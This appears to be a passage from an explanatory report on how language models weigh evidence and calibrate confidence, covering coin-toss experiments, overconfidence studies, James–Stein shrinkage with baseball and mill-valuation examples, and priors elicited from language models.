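*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much weight language models give to evidence in their prompts. The study tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model received earlier tosses of a coin either as a list of every outcome in order or as only the numbers of heads and tails. It then saw new tosses and re-estimated the coin's chance of heads.

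For this task there is an exact right answer. An observer who starts out with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After m further tosses with j heads, the probability becomes (k + j + 1) / (n + m + 2). Every toss counts the same, whether it is old or new and whether it came in a list or a count, so 64 old tosses should count four times as much as 16 new ones. To see how much they count for a model, Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in the old tosses, π, and in the new ones, κ, and fitted a line to the model's final estimates:

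final estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is the influence of the old tosses, S is the influence of the new ones and c is a constant. The weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses, is

w = m × a / S

For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. The weight, w, is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64. Using the ratio keeps w the same even if a model squeezes all its estimates towards 50 percent, because a and S shrink by the same factor.

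The nine models did not consistently treat 64 tosses as worth close to 64. The weight they gave them ranged from 20 to 53 tosses when they read a record and from 9 to 151 when they read a summary. The table shows results for the six Qwen models on two questions to which an ideal observer would give the same answer: how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and how likely the next toss is to be heads.

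| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did no better. On average, the six models with up to 32 billion parameters were off by a factor of 2.1, and the three largest by a factor of 2.5.

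The wrong weight leads to a wrong estimate as soon as new evidence arrives. Suppose 75 percent of the first 64 tosses were heads and only 4 of the next 16 are. The estimate should drop to about 65 percent. With a weight of 20 it would drop to 53 percent, and with a weight of 151 only to 70 percent. Too low a weight makes a model revise its estimate too much. Only too high a weight, which makes it revise too little, is overconfidence, so the experiment does not show that models in general overrate the evidence in their prompts.

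The three smallest models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. A model that gives every sample about the same weight will overrate the smallest ones most. This is the clearest case in these studies of thin data causing overconfidence by itself, since the right weight is known exactly for each number of tosses. Larger models gave more weight to larger samples, but not in proportion to their size. When the number of tosses grew eightfold, the weight grew fivefold in Qwen3-32B and 15-fold in Qwen3.8-27B.

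Writing the counts down largely fixed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated 64 tosses in either form as if there were 58 to 67, but they also followed the written total when they had miscounted. Li and colleagues conclude that these models work out their estimate afresh from the text each time rather than keeping a running tally of evidence.

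They also tested three of the newest commercial models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its result may depend on counts it writes out. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. The problem is therefore close to solved for coin tosses in some current models. Sales of mills are harder to count, because ten sales in the same valley during the same boom may be worth fewer than ten observations, and a model has to judge that before it can add the sales up.

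*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models' confidence grows with the evidence or only with the length of the conversation. Two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, played guessing games in which hints narrowed down a secret object or city. At some point the researchers replaced a real hint with an empty exchange, such as a question about whether the hint was valid and the answer "Yes". They measured confidence in five ways, which gave 40 comparisons. Real hints changed confidence significantly in 27 comparisons, and empty exchanges did so in 18.

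The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. In one method, they asked the model whether its guess was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". For the larger Qwen model in the city game, that probability rose from 52 to 67 percent after an empty hint and to 81 percent after a real one, so about half of the increase came without any information. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, empty hints mostly had little effect, but the percentages were far too high even before the hints. The larger Llama model stated 71 percent before the hint and 84 percent after a real one, in a game where it guessed right on only 19 percent of turns.

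Zhang and colleagues had more success when they instead asked whether the hints so far were enough to single out the answer, which is close to asking about the weight of evidence. In the larger Llama model, the probability of "yes" fell from 14 to 3 percent after an empty hint and rose to 28 percent after a real one. The method doesn't work for every model, because in the larger Qwen model the probability fell after real hints too.

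An older experiment removed evidence instead of adding it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o mathematics problems with a full worked solution, about half of the solution, or none of it. Its accuracy fell from 97 percent to 77 and then to 24, while its stated confidence fell only from 99 percent to 96 and then to 92. The researchers also varied how authoritative the evidence looked, for instance by attributing it to a reputable source or an anonymous post. Evidence that looked more authoritative raised confidence without reliably raising accuracy, much as Griffin and Tversky's distinction would suggest.

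Recent models can also adjust their probabilities very little in response to evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how far models shifted their probabilities for scientific hypotheses when given up to 16 pieces of evidence. From a starting probability of 50 percent, the average shift would have taken Qwen3 without reasoning to 73 percent for the correct verdict, but Claude Opus 5 only to 58 percent. A small shift may be the right response if the evidence was weak or the model already knew the information.

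### Few training examples

Training a model on few examples doesn't necessarily make it more overconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small network called Laya to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. They used between 143 and 2,818 labelled examples and tested each version on 1,065 new ones.

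| Training examples | Accuracy, percent | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3 | 6.7 |
| 281 | 74.6 | 9.6 |
| 564 | 79.8 | 4.1 |
| 987 | 82.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,413 | 84.8 | 6.2 |
| 2,108 | 87.0 | 6.1 |
| 2,818 | 86.9 | 7.0 |

Accuracy rose with more examples, but calibration did not steadily improve. Laya's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points after 143 examples and by 6.6 points after all 2,818. Most dataset sizes were tested with a single training run, and calibration varied about as much between repeated runs as between sizes, so the results don't show a clear effect of the amount of data on calibration. Before this training, Laya already chose correctly 69 percent of the time, so it was not learning the task from nothing.

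The result changed when Khan and Misri trained the network for longer on the small sets. Normally the network went through its examples four times, which meant 12 rounds of adjustment with 143 examples and 160 with the full set. The researchers then repeated the examples in the small sets to reach about 160 rounds there too. Calibration error rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points with 143 examples and from 5.3 to 13.1 points with 564, while accuracy rose by only 1.9 points in each case. A network with less data was therefore much worse calibrated when the amount of training was the same.

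A simpler explanation fits these results almost as well as the idea that thin data causes overconfidence by itself. Long training on a small set may only have kept the network's confidence from falling along with its accuracy. After training on the full set, the network's average confidence was about 93.5 percent. If its confidence had stayed at that level with fewer examples, the drop in accuracy alone would have opened a gap of 17 points with 143 examples and 13 points with 564, which is close to the errors that Khan and Misri measured. They also did each long run only once, and all the test items came from the same source as the training examples, which is an easier test than a new kind of building would be.

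Some facts appear only a few times even in the enormous amounts of text used to train large language models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on such facts, describes how this leads to errors. A rare fact causes few adjustments to the model during training, and later adjustments from common material can undo them. When a user asks about the fact, the model tends to give a fluent, plausible wrong answer instead of expressing doubt, and its confidence does not fall in proportion to how rare the fact is.

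*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares shopping recommendations for Amazon users looking for popular products with those for users looking for obscure ones. The share of recommended items that were in the catalogue fell from 52 to 28 percent for a Mistral model and from 50 to 40 percent for a Claude model, but both models' average confidence stayed essentially the same. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and a second model were worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones, with rarity measured by Wikipedia page visits. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports worse calibration for extremely rare diseases than for less rare ones.

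*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) seems to show the opposite, since models in its multiple-choice tests were most overconfident when they chose a well-known name. Their average confidence stayed between 54 and 59 percent however popular the chosen name was, but they were right 45 percent of the time with the least popular names and only 3 percent with the most popular. The results are compatible because this study groups answers by how famous the chosen name is, while the others group questions by how obscure their subject is. A model that knows little about the right answer may pick a famous wrong one. When the right answer was "none of the above", models chose it 11 percent of the time and the most popular name 34 percent. With the mill, a model would make the same kind of mistake if it gave the price of a better-known building and was as confident as it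 should be only when pricing that building.

### Overconfidence where data is plentiful

Models remain overconfident even when they have plenty of information, so thin data is unlikely to be the main cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning made the models slightly more accurate but increased their calibration error by 13 points on average. Presenting the questions in a chat format added nearly 3 more points.

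The same researchers then showed the models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they measured it, when the answer appeared as the model's own. Each model had the same training data in both cases, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Part of a model's overconfidence about the mill may likewise come from assessing its own valuation rather than from a lack of data about mills, and asking it to assess the valuation as if someone else had written it might reduce that part.

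To find out whether thin data itself makes a model more overconfident, researchers would have to compare cases with different amounts of data on which the model is equally accurate. They could choose a hundred questions about obscure buildings and a hundred about ordinary houses so that the model gets 60 percent of each set right, then see whether it states more confidence about the obscure ones. In most of the studies, accuracy and the amount of data change together, so the studies can't separate their effects. The coin experiment avoids this problem because it compares each weight with a known right answer, but it involves only counting.

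The answer affects how a lender can correct the model's range for the mill. If confidence only falls too slowly as questions get harder, the lender can measure how much too narrow the model's ranges are on other difficult properties with known prices, and widen the mill's range by the same factor. If thin data causes additional overconfidence, that factor will be too small, and the lender would have to estimate the rest from buildings with as few comparables as the mill. Only ten sales of converted mills are available for that estimate.

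## How much can be borrowed from better-known cases?

Ten mill sales are too few to estimate the model's average error on mills precisely, but the lender also has sales of chapels, warehouses, farmhouses and thousands of ordinary homes. The model's errors on those buildings are some evidence about its error on a mill. Shrinkage is the standard way to use such evidence. It moves an estimate based on few data towards the average of a larger group, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is.

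### The weight on the mills' own sales

Suppose the lender works out the model's average error for each type of building. Write x for the mills' average error and s for its standard error. Write M for the average across all types, and τ for the standard deviation of the types' true average errors around M. The lender can mix the two averages, with a weight w on the mills' own:

estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × M

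The mixture can be wrong because ten sales give a noisy average, or because mills really do differ from other buildings. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, show that its expected squared error, averaged over types, is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The mills' own sales therefore get more weight when types differ a lot and less when the mills' average is noisy.

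The ten errors average 3.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points and a standard error of 4.5. If the average errors for different types of building have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight on the mills' own average is 9/(9 + 20.3), or 0.31, and the estimated error for mills shrinks from 3.9 to 1.2 percent. The corrected valuation is about 810,000 euros instead of 831,000. For a type with a thousand sales and the same scatter, the weight would be 0.98, and the estimate would borrow almost nothing from the other types.

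Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive the same kind of average from Bayes' rule. The spread of types around M is the prior, the distribution before the mills' own sales are considered. If both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, the posterior, the distribution after the sales are considered, is a bell curve centred on the weighted average. Its variance is ws², or 6.2 here, so the uncertainty about the mills' average error falls from 4.5 points to 2.5.

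For one sale, the scatter of individual sales adds 202.8 to this variance, for a total of 209 and a standard deviation of 14.5 points. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from −22.6 to +25.0 percent, or about 619,000 to 1,000,000 euros. Without shrinkage, the range would be 635,000 to 1,028,000. Shrinkage moves the range down but narrows it by only 3 percent, because it does not reduce the scatter. It would help a lender with a hundred mills much more, cutting the typical error in the lender's average result from 4.7 points to 2.9, because most of the scatter averages out across that many mills.

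This calculation treats the 14.2-point scatter as known, although that figure also comes from only ten sales. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true scatter could easily be anywhere from 10 to 26 points. The usual correction for estimating the scatter from ten cases replaces 1.645 with 1.833, which widens the range to roughly 598,000 to 1,022,000 euros. The lender could also borrow from other types here, by shrinking the mills' scatter towards theirs. The calculation also takes M and τ as given, and nobody has yet explained where the 3 points came from.

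### James and Stein's result

In 1961, Charles Stein and his former student Willard James published a rule that takes the amount of shrinkage from the data. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, use a version that shrinks k groups towards their common average:

estimate = common average + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (group's own average − common average)

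V is the sum of the groups' squared distances from the common average, measured in standard errors. If the groups were really identical, chance alone would make V about k − 1, and the rule would remove most of the apparent differences. If the groups differ greatly, V is large and the rule barely changes the differences.

Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, states a guarantee for this rule when there are four or more groups whose averages have independent, bell-shaped noise of the same size. The rule's expected total squared error is then lower than that of the groups' own averages, whatever the true values are. The groups can be unrelated, and their true values need not come from a common distribution, so Stein's result does not depend on exchangeability.

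The gain can be very small, though. With 18 groups, and squared error measured in units of one average's squared standard error, the unshrunk averages have an expected total error of 18. If the groups' true values are all equal, the expected total after shrinkage is at most 3, by Efron and Morris's bound. If the true values are spread ten times as widely as the noise, the bound is about 17.9. A lender who pooled mills with unrelated quantities would not increase the expected total error, but would reduce it very little.

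Efron and Morris tested the rule on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. Their early averages ran from .156 to .400, with a common average of .265. V was about 19, and luck alone would have produced about 17, so the rule kept only 21 percent of each player's distance from the common average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 in the same units, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

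Most of this improvement came from ignoring the players' own records. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) reports that predicting .265 for everyone would have given a mean squared error 13 percent higher than that of the shrunken estimates. Using each player's own early average gave an error three and a half times that of the shrunken estimates. We can learn little about a player from forty-five attempts, or about mills from ten sales.

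### When pooling harms one member

The guarantee applies only to the total error over all groups, so the estimate for any one group can still get worse. The player with the .400 average was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because they knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptionally good. Shrinkage predicted .290 for him, and he hit .346. Efron calls this the Clemente problem: a low total error can hide poor estimates for the cases that really are unusual. This is a serious objection for the owner of a watermill, because better estimates for chapels and warehouses help the lender but not the owner.

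Fairall and Glinnan give the exact condition for harm when the centre M is fixed. Write D for the distance between a group's true value and M. Pooling increases the expected squared error for that group if

D² > s² × (1 + w)/(1 − w)

With the weight from the shrinkage formula, the right-hand side simplifies to s² + 2τ². For the mills it is 38.3, so pooling makes the estimate worse if the model's true average error on mills is more than 6.2 points from zero. Without pooling, the estimate's typical error is 4.5 points. With pooling, it rises to 7.1 if the model's true average error is 10 percent and falls to 1.4 if the true average is zero.

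If types vary by 3 points around zero, only about 4 percent of them are at least 6.2 points from zero. Given the ten sales, the chance that mills are that far from zero is about 2 percent. But an assessor with no prior view about building types would put that chance at about 32 percent from the same sales. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the assumption that types vary by 3 points.

Efron and Morris calculate that with 18 groups, pooling can multiply the expected squared error for one of them by as much as 4.6. Pooling made Clemente's estimate only slightly worse. His early average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .056 too low, so shrinkage moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far.

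The same division between total and individual results appears in training data for AI systems. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers roughly as people would, but people use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a correction for each of 1,394 raters and shrank it towards the average correction. Compared with using one correction for everyone, this reduced prediction error by 8.6 percent, while separate, unshrunk corrections reduced it by 7.0 percent. Shrinkage did better than the separate corrections for 77.3 percent of raters, and did the same or worse for the rest.

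One reply is that the owner cannot tell in advance whether pooling will make the mill's estimate worse. If nothing distinguishes mills from other types except their ten sales, the owner's best guide is the average result over all types, which favors pooling. This reply fails once someone knows a reason why mills are different, such as valuable water rights, because the general average is then the wrong value to pull the estimate toward.

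The lender can then shrink towards a more specific value than the overall average. *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models*, a 2015 paper, applies shrinkage to a later set of 567 baseball players. Shrinking every player towards one average cut prediction error to 53 percent of the error from using the players' own averages. Shrinking each player towards a prediction based on his number of attempts and whether he was a pitcher cut it to 18 percent. Similarly, the lender could shrink the mill's estimate towards the error expected for a riverside building with water rights. This works only for differences that the lender has recorded and that enough other buildings share.

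### Letting an exceptional case escape

Efron and Morris's remedy limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate. In their limited-translation rule, each player's estimate follows the James–Stein rule until it has moved a set distance from his average, and then stops. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, the worst possible expected error for one player falls from 4.6 times the unpooled error to 1.52 times, and the rule keeps 80 percent of the expected reduction in error from pooling. Clemente's estimate rises to .351, close to the .346 he achieved.

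Pericchi and Pérez change the prior instead. They trace the problem to the bell curve, which moves every group the same proportion of the way to the centre, however extreme the group is. Assuming a larger τ doesn't solve this, because it reduces shrinkage for ordinary players too. *Learning from a lot* (2017) gives the variance of the 18 players' later averages as 0.00143. Using that figure would raise the weight on a player's own average only from 0.21 to about 0.25, and Clemente's estimate to just under .300. Similarly, when *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) artificially improved Clemente's record, the James–Stein rule shrank all 18 players less.

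A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme groups more probability than a bell curve does. Under a double-exponential prior, the distance an estimate moves levels off as the group becomes more extreme, much as it does under the limited-translation rule. Under a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the distance first grows and then falls towards zero. With a Cauchy prior whose middle half is as wide as that of the bell curve used for the mills, the 3.9 percent error would still shrink to about 1.2 percent. But if the ten mills had averaged 20 percent, the bell curve would have shrunk that to 6.1 percent and the Cauchy prior only to about 17.5 percent.

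The table compares these methods for five of the players.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Full shrinkage | Limited translation | Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .314 | .346 |
| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .301 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .226 | .200 |

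The Cauchy prior reduced mean squared error over all 18 players by 5 percent compared with the bell curve. The limited-translation rule with this limit increased total error somewhat, although a looser limit reduced it. Both remedies worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, a good hitter who had started the season badly. His early record looked almost as exceptional as Clemente's, in the other direction, but it was mostly bad luck. Forty-five attempts were too few to tell the two cases apart without knowledge from other seasons, and no equivalent knowledge exists for a new kind of building.

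### How much do the groups really differ?

All these methods need a value for τ or something equivalent. A hierarchical model has two levels, in which individual sales scatter around the average for their type and the types' averages scatter around a common centre. Empirical Bayes estimates the centre and τ from all the types, then uses them as if they were known. A simple way to estimate τ² is to subtract the variance that noise would produce from the variance of the types' averages. If the result is negative, the usual practice is to set it to zero, as Raj does.

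With few groups, this estimate is very unreliable. Suppose the lender has five types of building, each with a standard error of 4.5 points like the mills, and that τ is really 3. The types' averages then have an expected variance of 29.3, of which 20.3 is noise. About 40 percent of the time, the observed variance will be below 20.3 and the estimate of τ will be zero. The formula then gives the mills' own sales no weight. It also puts the uncertainty about their average error at zero, so the lender would treat that error as exactly known, which five noisy averages cannot justify. One time in forty, the estimate of τ will exceed 7.8, which gives the mills a weight of at least 0.75.

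Adding more groups improves the estimate of the variance between them only slowly. Efron and Morris also studied rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. Their best estimate of the variance between cities was 0.0122, but they considered anything from 0.0040 to 0.0372 plausible. For a city whose rate has a standard error of 0.073, the lower limit puts a weight of 0.43 on the city's own data, and the upper limit puts a weight of 0.87 on it.

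A prior on τ can prevent the worst of these errors. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) describes priors that keep a single best estimate of τ away from zero but let it come as close as the data require. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, warns of serious problems with the inverse-gamma prior, which was meant to be uninformative. He recommends a flat prior on τ itself or, when there are few groups, a half-t prior, which makes very large values less likely. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy, a type of half-t prior, as the default. An appraiser might also supply the prior, and some researchers now ask language models for one.

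A full Bayesian treatment averages over all plausible values of τ. Suppose that, after all the sales, values of 1, 3 and 10 points are equally likely. The corrections for the mill are then 0.2, 1.2 and 3.2 percent, and their average is 1.5. The uncertainty about that average includes the spread among the three corrections, so it is 3.1 points instead of the 2.5 we get by assuming τ is 3. For one sale, this difference is negligible compared with the scatter, but a lender with many mills would be overconfident if it ignored the difference.

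In the baseball data, the shape of the prior mattered more than whether the analysis was fully Bayesian. With a bell-curve prior, Pericchi and Pérez found almost the same total error for the empirical and full Bayesian versions, though the full version shrank Clemente's estimate slightly more, to .282. τ is less uncertain with 18 groups than it would be with five, so this result may understate what the full version adds for a lender with only a few types of building.

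### Choosing how strongly to pool

Fairall and Glinnan add a setting, λ, that controls the strength of pooling. At λ = 0 each group stands alone, and at λ = 1 the model pools as the assumed τ implies. Doubling λ has the same effect on the weight as halving τ². They advise researchers to report results for a range of strengths instead of choosing one. Here is such a range for the mill, again with the scatter treated as known:

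| Assumed τ, in points | Weight on mills | Correction, percent | 90 percent range, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 614,000 to 989,000 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 619,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 627,000 to 1,013,000 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 631,000 to 1,021,000 |
| No pooling | 1.00 | 3.9 | 635,000 to 1,028,000 |

The choice hardly affects the owner's range for one sale, but the lender's average correction depends mainly on an assumption.

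Researchers can use cross-validation to choose a single strength of borrowing. They leave out each group in turn, predict it from the others and keep the strength that gives the best predictions. Fairall and Glinnan treat this only as a rule of thumb, because a handful of groups is too few to identify the best value reliably.

Their simulation shows how a poor choice can increase error. They simulated ten groups of firms and estimated how each group's revenue depended on its capital, using priors centred on plausible but wrong values. With 20 firms in each group, pooling at λ = 1 cut the typical error in one parameter from 5.87 to 1.87. With 1,000 firms in each group, it raised the error from 0.27 to 0.56, because there was little noise left to remove but the estimates were still pulled towards the wrong values. The James–Stein guarantee does not cover this case, since it applies to a rule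 that reduces shrinkage when the data show that groups differ.

Pooling also can't supply information that is missing from every group. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) modelled how new words spread, with separate rates for speakers adopting a word and abandoning it, and a number for the influence of one community on another. They simulated 40 sets of eight words and fitted the model to each whole set and, separately, to a single word from it. Pooling made the ranges 2.1 times narrower for the adoption rate, 1.7 times narrower for the influence between communities and 1.3 times narrower for the abandonment rate. The pooled ranges still contained the true values in at least 38 of the 40 sets.

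While a word is rare, its frequency depends almost entirely on adoption minus abandonment and on adoption times influence. Different values can therefore produce nearly identical curves. An adoption rate of 0.184, an abandonment rate of 0.336 and an influence of 1.304 give a curve that differs by at most 0.14 percent from the one given by 0.300, 0.452 and 0.800. Word counts also can't separate how often speakers use a word from how often the archive records it, because the counts reflect only the product of the two. Adding words does not remove this second ambiguity, because every word has it. Area and colleagues warn that a pooled range can become narrow partly because the model assumes a particular distribution across words.

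The mills could have the same problem. If the lender's sales all took place during one boom, the 3.9 percent average error combines the model's bias with the rise in prices after each valuation. Adding sales of chapels and farmhouses from the same boom would make the estimate of this combined error more precise, but would not show how much of the error will remain when the boom ends.

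## Can a pretrained model supply the missing knowledge?

The lender's own sales can't show how much of the mills' 3.9 percent average error came from the boom, or how much water rights add to a price. A language model has trained on text about both. Researchers have started asking such models for a prior, which they combine with the data they have. Another kind of network, pretrained only on simulated tables, has learned which patterns are common in small datasets but contains no facts about mills.

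### Asking for a centre and a spread

The lender could ask a language model how far mill prices exceed this kind of valuation on average, and how uncertain that figure is. The prompt has to separate uncertainty about the average from the scatter of individual sales. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) explain this distinction in their prompts. They ask the model to choose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve or a skewed curve for prices, and to state its parameters.

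Suppose the model's estimate is 6 percent, with a spread of 4 points. The calculation is the same as for shrinkage, with 6 percent replacing the average over building types. The ten sales get a weight of 16/(16 + 20.3), or 0.44, so the combined estimate is 0.44 × 3.9 + 0.56 × 6 = 5.1 percent. This raises the corrected valuation to about 841,000 euros.

The prior's spread determines how much the real sales count. Individual errors scatter by 14.2 points, so a prior with a spread of τ points has the same weight as (14.2/τ)² sales. With a spread of 4 points, the prior counts as much as about 13 sales, more than the ten the lender has. With a spread of 1 point, it would count as much as about 200, and the ten real sales would barely matter.

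In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) use priors for regression coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, such as the price of an extra 100 square metres in a house of the same age and location. Twenty sales are too few to estimate eight coefficients well. Zou and Liu describe the dataset and each feature to a language model, and ask it for a centre, a spread and a one-sentence reason for every coefficient.

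### How many data points a prior is worth

Renda and colleagues tested priors for 178 statistics: 43 on salaries in job advertisements, 61 on company funding and 74 from an American health survey. Most of the statistics describe subgroups defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Models are unlikely to have seen these exact figures. The researchers compared each prior with an estimate made by updating a flat prior, which favors no value, on a few random records from the same subgroup.

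The six models, which included GPT-4o and o4-mini, gave priors worth about five records, though some models did significantly worse. If a prior for the mills were also worth five sales, its spread should be about 6.4 points instead of 4, and the combined estimate would be 4.6 percent instead of 5.1.

The table shows how often o4-mini's prior came closer to the truth than a flat prior updated with the records. For "Combined", the researchers updated o4-mini's prior with the same records. All figures are percentages.

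| Records | Salaries, prior alone | Salaries, combined | Funding, prior alone | Funding, combined | Health, prior alone | Health, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0 | 71.4 | 50.8 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 21.7 | 69.0 | 50.8 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 65.1 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 56.6 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 70.5 | 50.8 | 81.6 | 37.8 | 50.4 |

For salaries, the prior alone was rarely more accurate than an estimate from 30 records, but adding it to those records improved the estimate 70 percent of the time. This is likely because the models' spreads for salaries were too wide, so the prior moved the estimate only slightly, and the table counts even small improvements. For funding, the prior did as well against 30 records as against five. A few very large companies probably dominate average funding, so even 30 records would give a poor estimate of it.

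The stated spreads were a poor guide to how accurate a prior was. In a calibrated bell curve, 80 percent of true values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For company funding, it took about three standard deviations to cover 80 percent even with the best models, so their spreads were less than half as wide as they should have been. Narrower spreads went with smaller errors on the health questions, but not reliably on the other two subjects. Changing the prompt, the answer format or the reasoning effort made little difference. The lender therefore can't tell from the 4-point spread whether the model has useful information about mills.

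### Knowledge or memory

A prior might look good only because the model remembers a well-known dataset. Zou and Liu checked for this with Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in regressions with as few as 20 rows. They compared the models' priors with standard ones that shrink every coefficient towards zero. When they replaced the feature names with numbers, Claude's priors were all centred on zero with the same broad spread, and Gemini's were centred on or near zero. Anything the models' priors add to the standard ones must therefore come from the names and descriptions.

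They then used 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's prior gave a prediction error 5.8 percent lower than the best standard prior's. The advantage fell to 2.2 percent with 50 sales and disappeared with 100.

Nearly all of this gain came from homes outside the range of the 20 sales, which is encouraging for the owner of a mill. But on older housing data from California, Claude's prior did best on ordinary cases, and a few extreme ones made its overall error 25 percent higher than that of the best standard prior.

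Three further problems had coefficients that followed from a formula in physics or economics, such as the one for pressure loss along a pipe. The prompt described the setting without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and centred every irrelevant one on exactly zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. A model could likewise correctly predict that water rights raise a mill's price but get the size of the increase wrong.

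Zou and Liu also tested Gemini's priors on 18 outside datasets, chosen by a rule written in advance. With 20 rows, the priors reduced error on six datasets, by 1.7 to 7.4 percent, compared with the best standard prior. On eight, the difference was small. On the other four, error rose by 9 to 57 percent. The worst case was a simulated dataset about pollen, whose description did not match how its numbers had been generated. A stronger model might do better. On a breast cancer dataset, Claude's prior improved the log score by 11 percent, while Gemini's worsened it by 16 percent. But across the 18 datasets, Gemini's losses were much larger than its gains, and a lender with ten sales could not easily tell which to expect.

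### Why twenty answers are worth about one

Asking a model for a prior twenty times and averaging the answers is unlikely to improve it much, because averaging works best when the errors are independent, and these are highly correlated. Zou and Liu found that the correlation between the errors in two answers averaged 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same prompt, a reworded prompt or another company's model.

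Suppose that each answer has an expected squared error of v, and that the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The average of K answers then has an expected squared error of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. With a correlation of 0.95, twenty answers reduce the expected squared error to 0.9525v, so they are worth 1.05 independent answers. The typical error falls by 2.4 percent, whereas it would fall by 78 percent if the answers were independent. When Zou and Liu averaged twenty real answers from Gemini, the average was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

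Some methods go further and multiply the twenty distributions together, which is correct only if each answer is separate evidence. For the mill, the error would build up like this:

1. Suppose the true average error for mills is zero, but the model answers 6 percent with a spread of 4 points. Its 95 percent range is −1.8 to 13.8 percent, which contains the truth.
2. The model gives the same answer nineteen more times.
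3. Multiplying twenty identical bell curves leaves the centre at 6 and divides the variance by 20, from 16 to 0.8. The spread falls to 0.9 points, and the range becomes 4.2 to 7.8 percent, which excludes the truth.
4. This prior has the weight of about 250 sales, so the ten real sales move the estimate only from 6 to 5.9 percent.

Asking the model for more answers narrows the range without moving it closer to the truth. In Zou and Liu's experiment, going from one answer to twenty reduced the coverage of 90 percent ranges for the coefficients from 76 to 10 percent on a diabetes dataset, and from 42 percent to zero on a dataset based on California housing. A safer method averages the centres of the ranges and adds the variance between the answers to their average stated variance. With this method, twenty identical answers leave the spread at 4 points.

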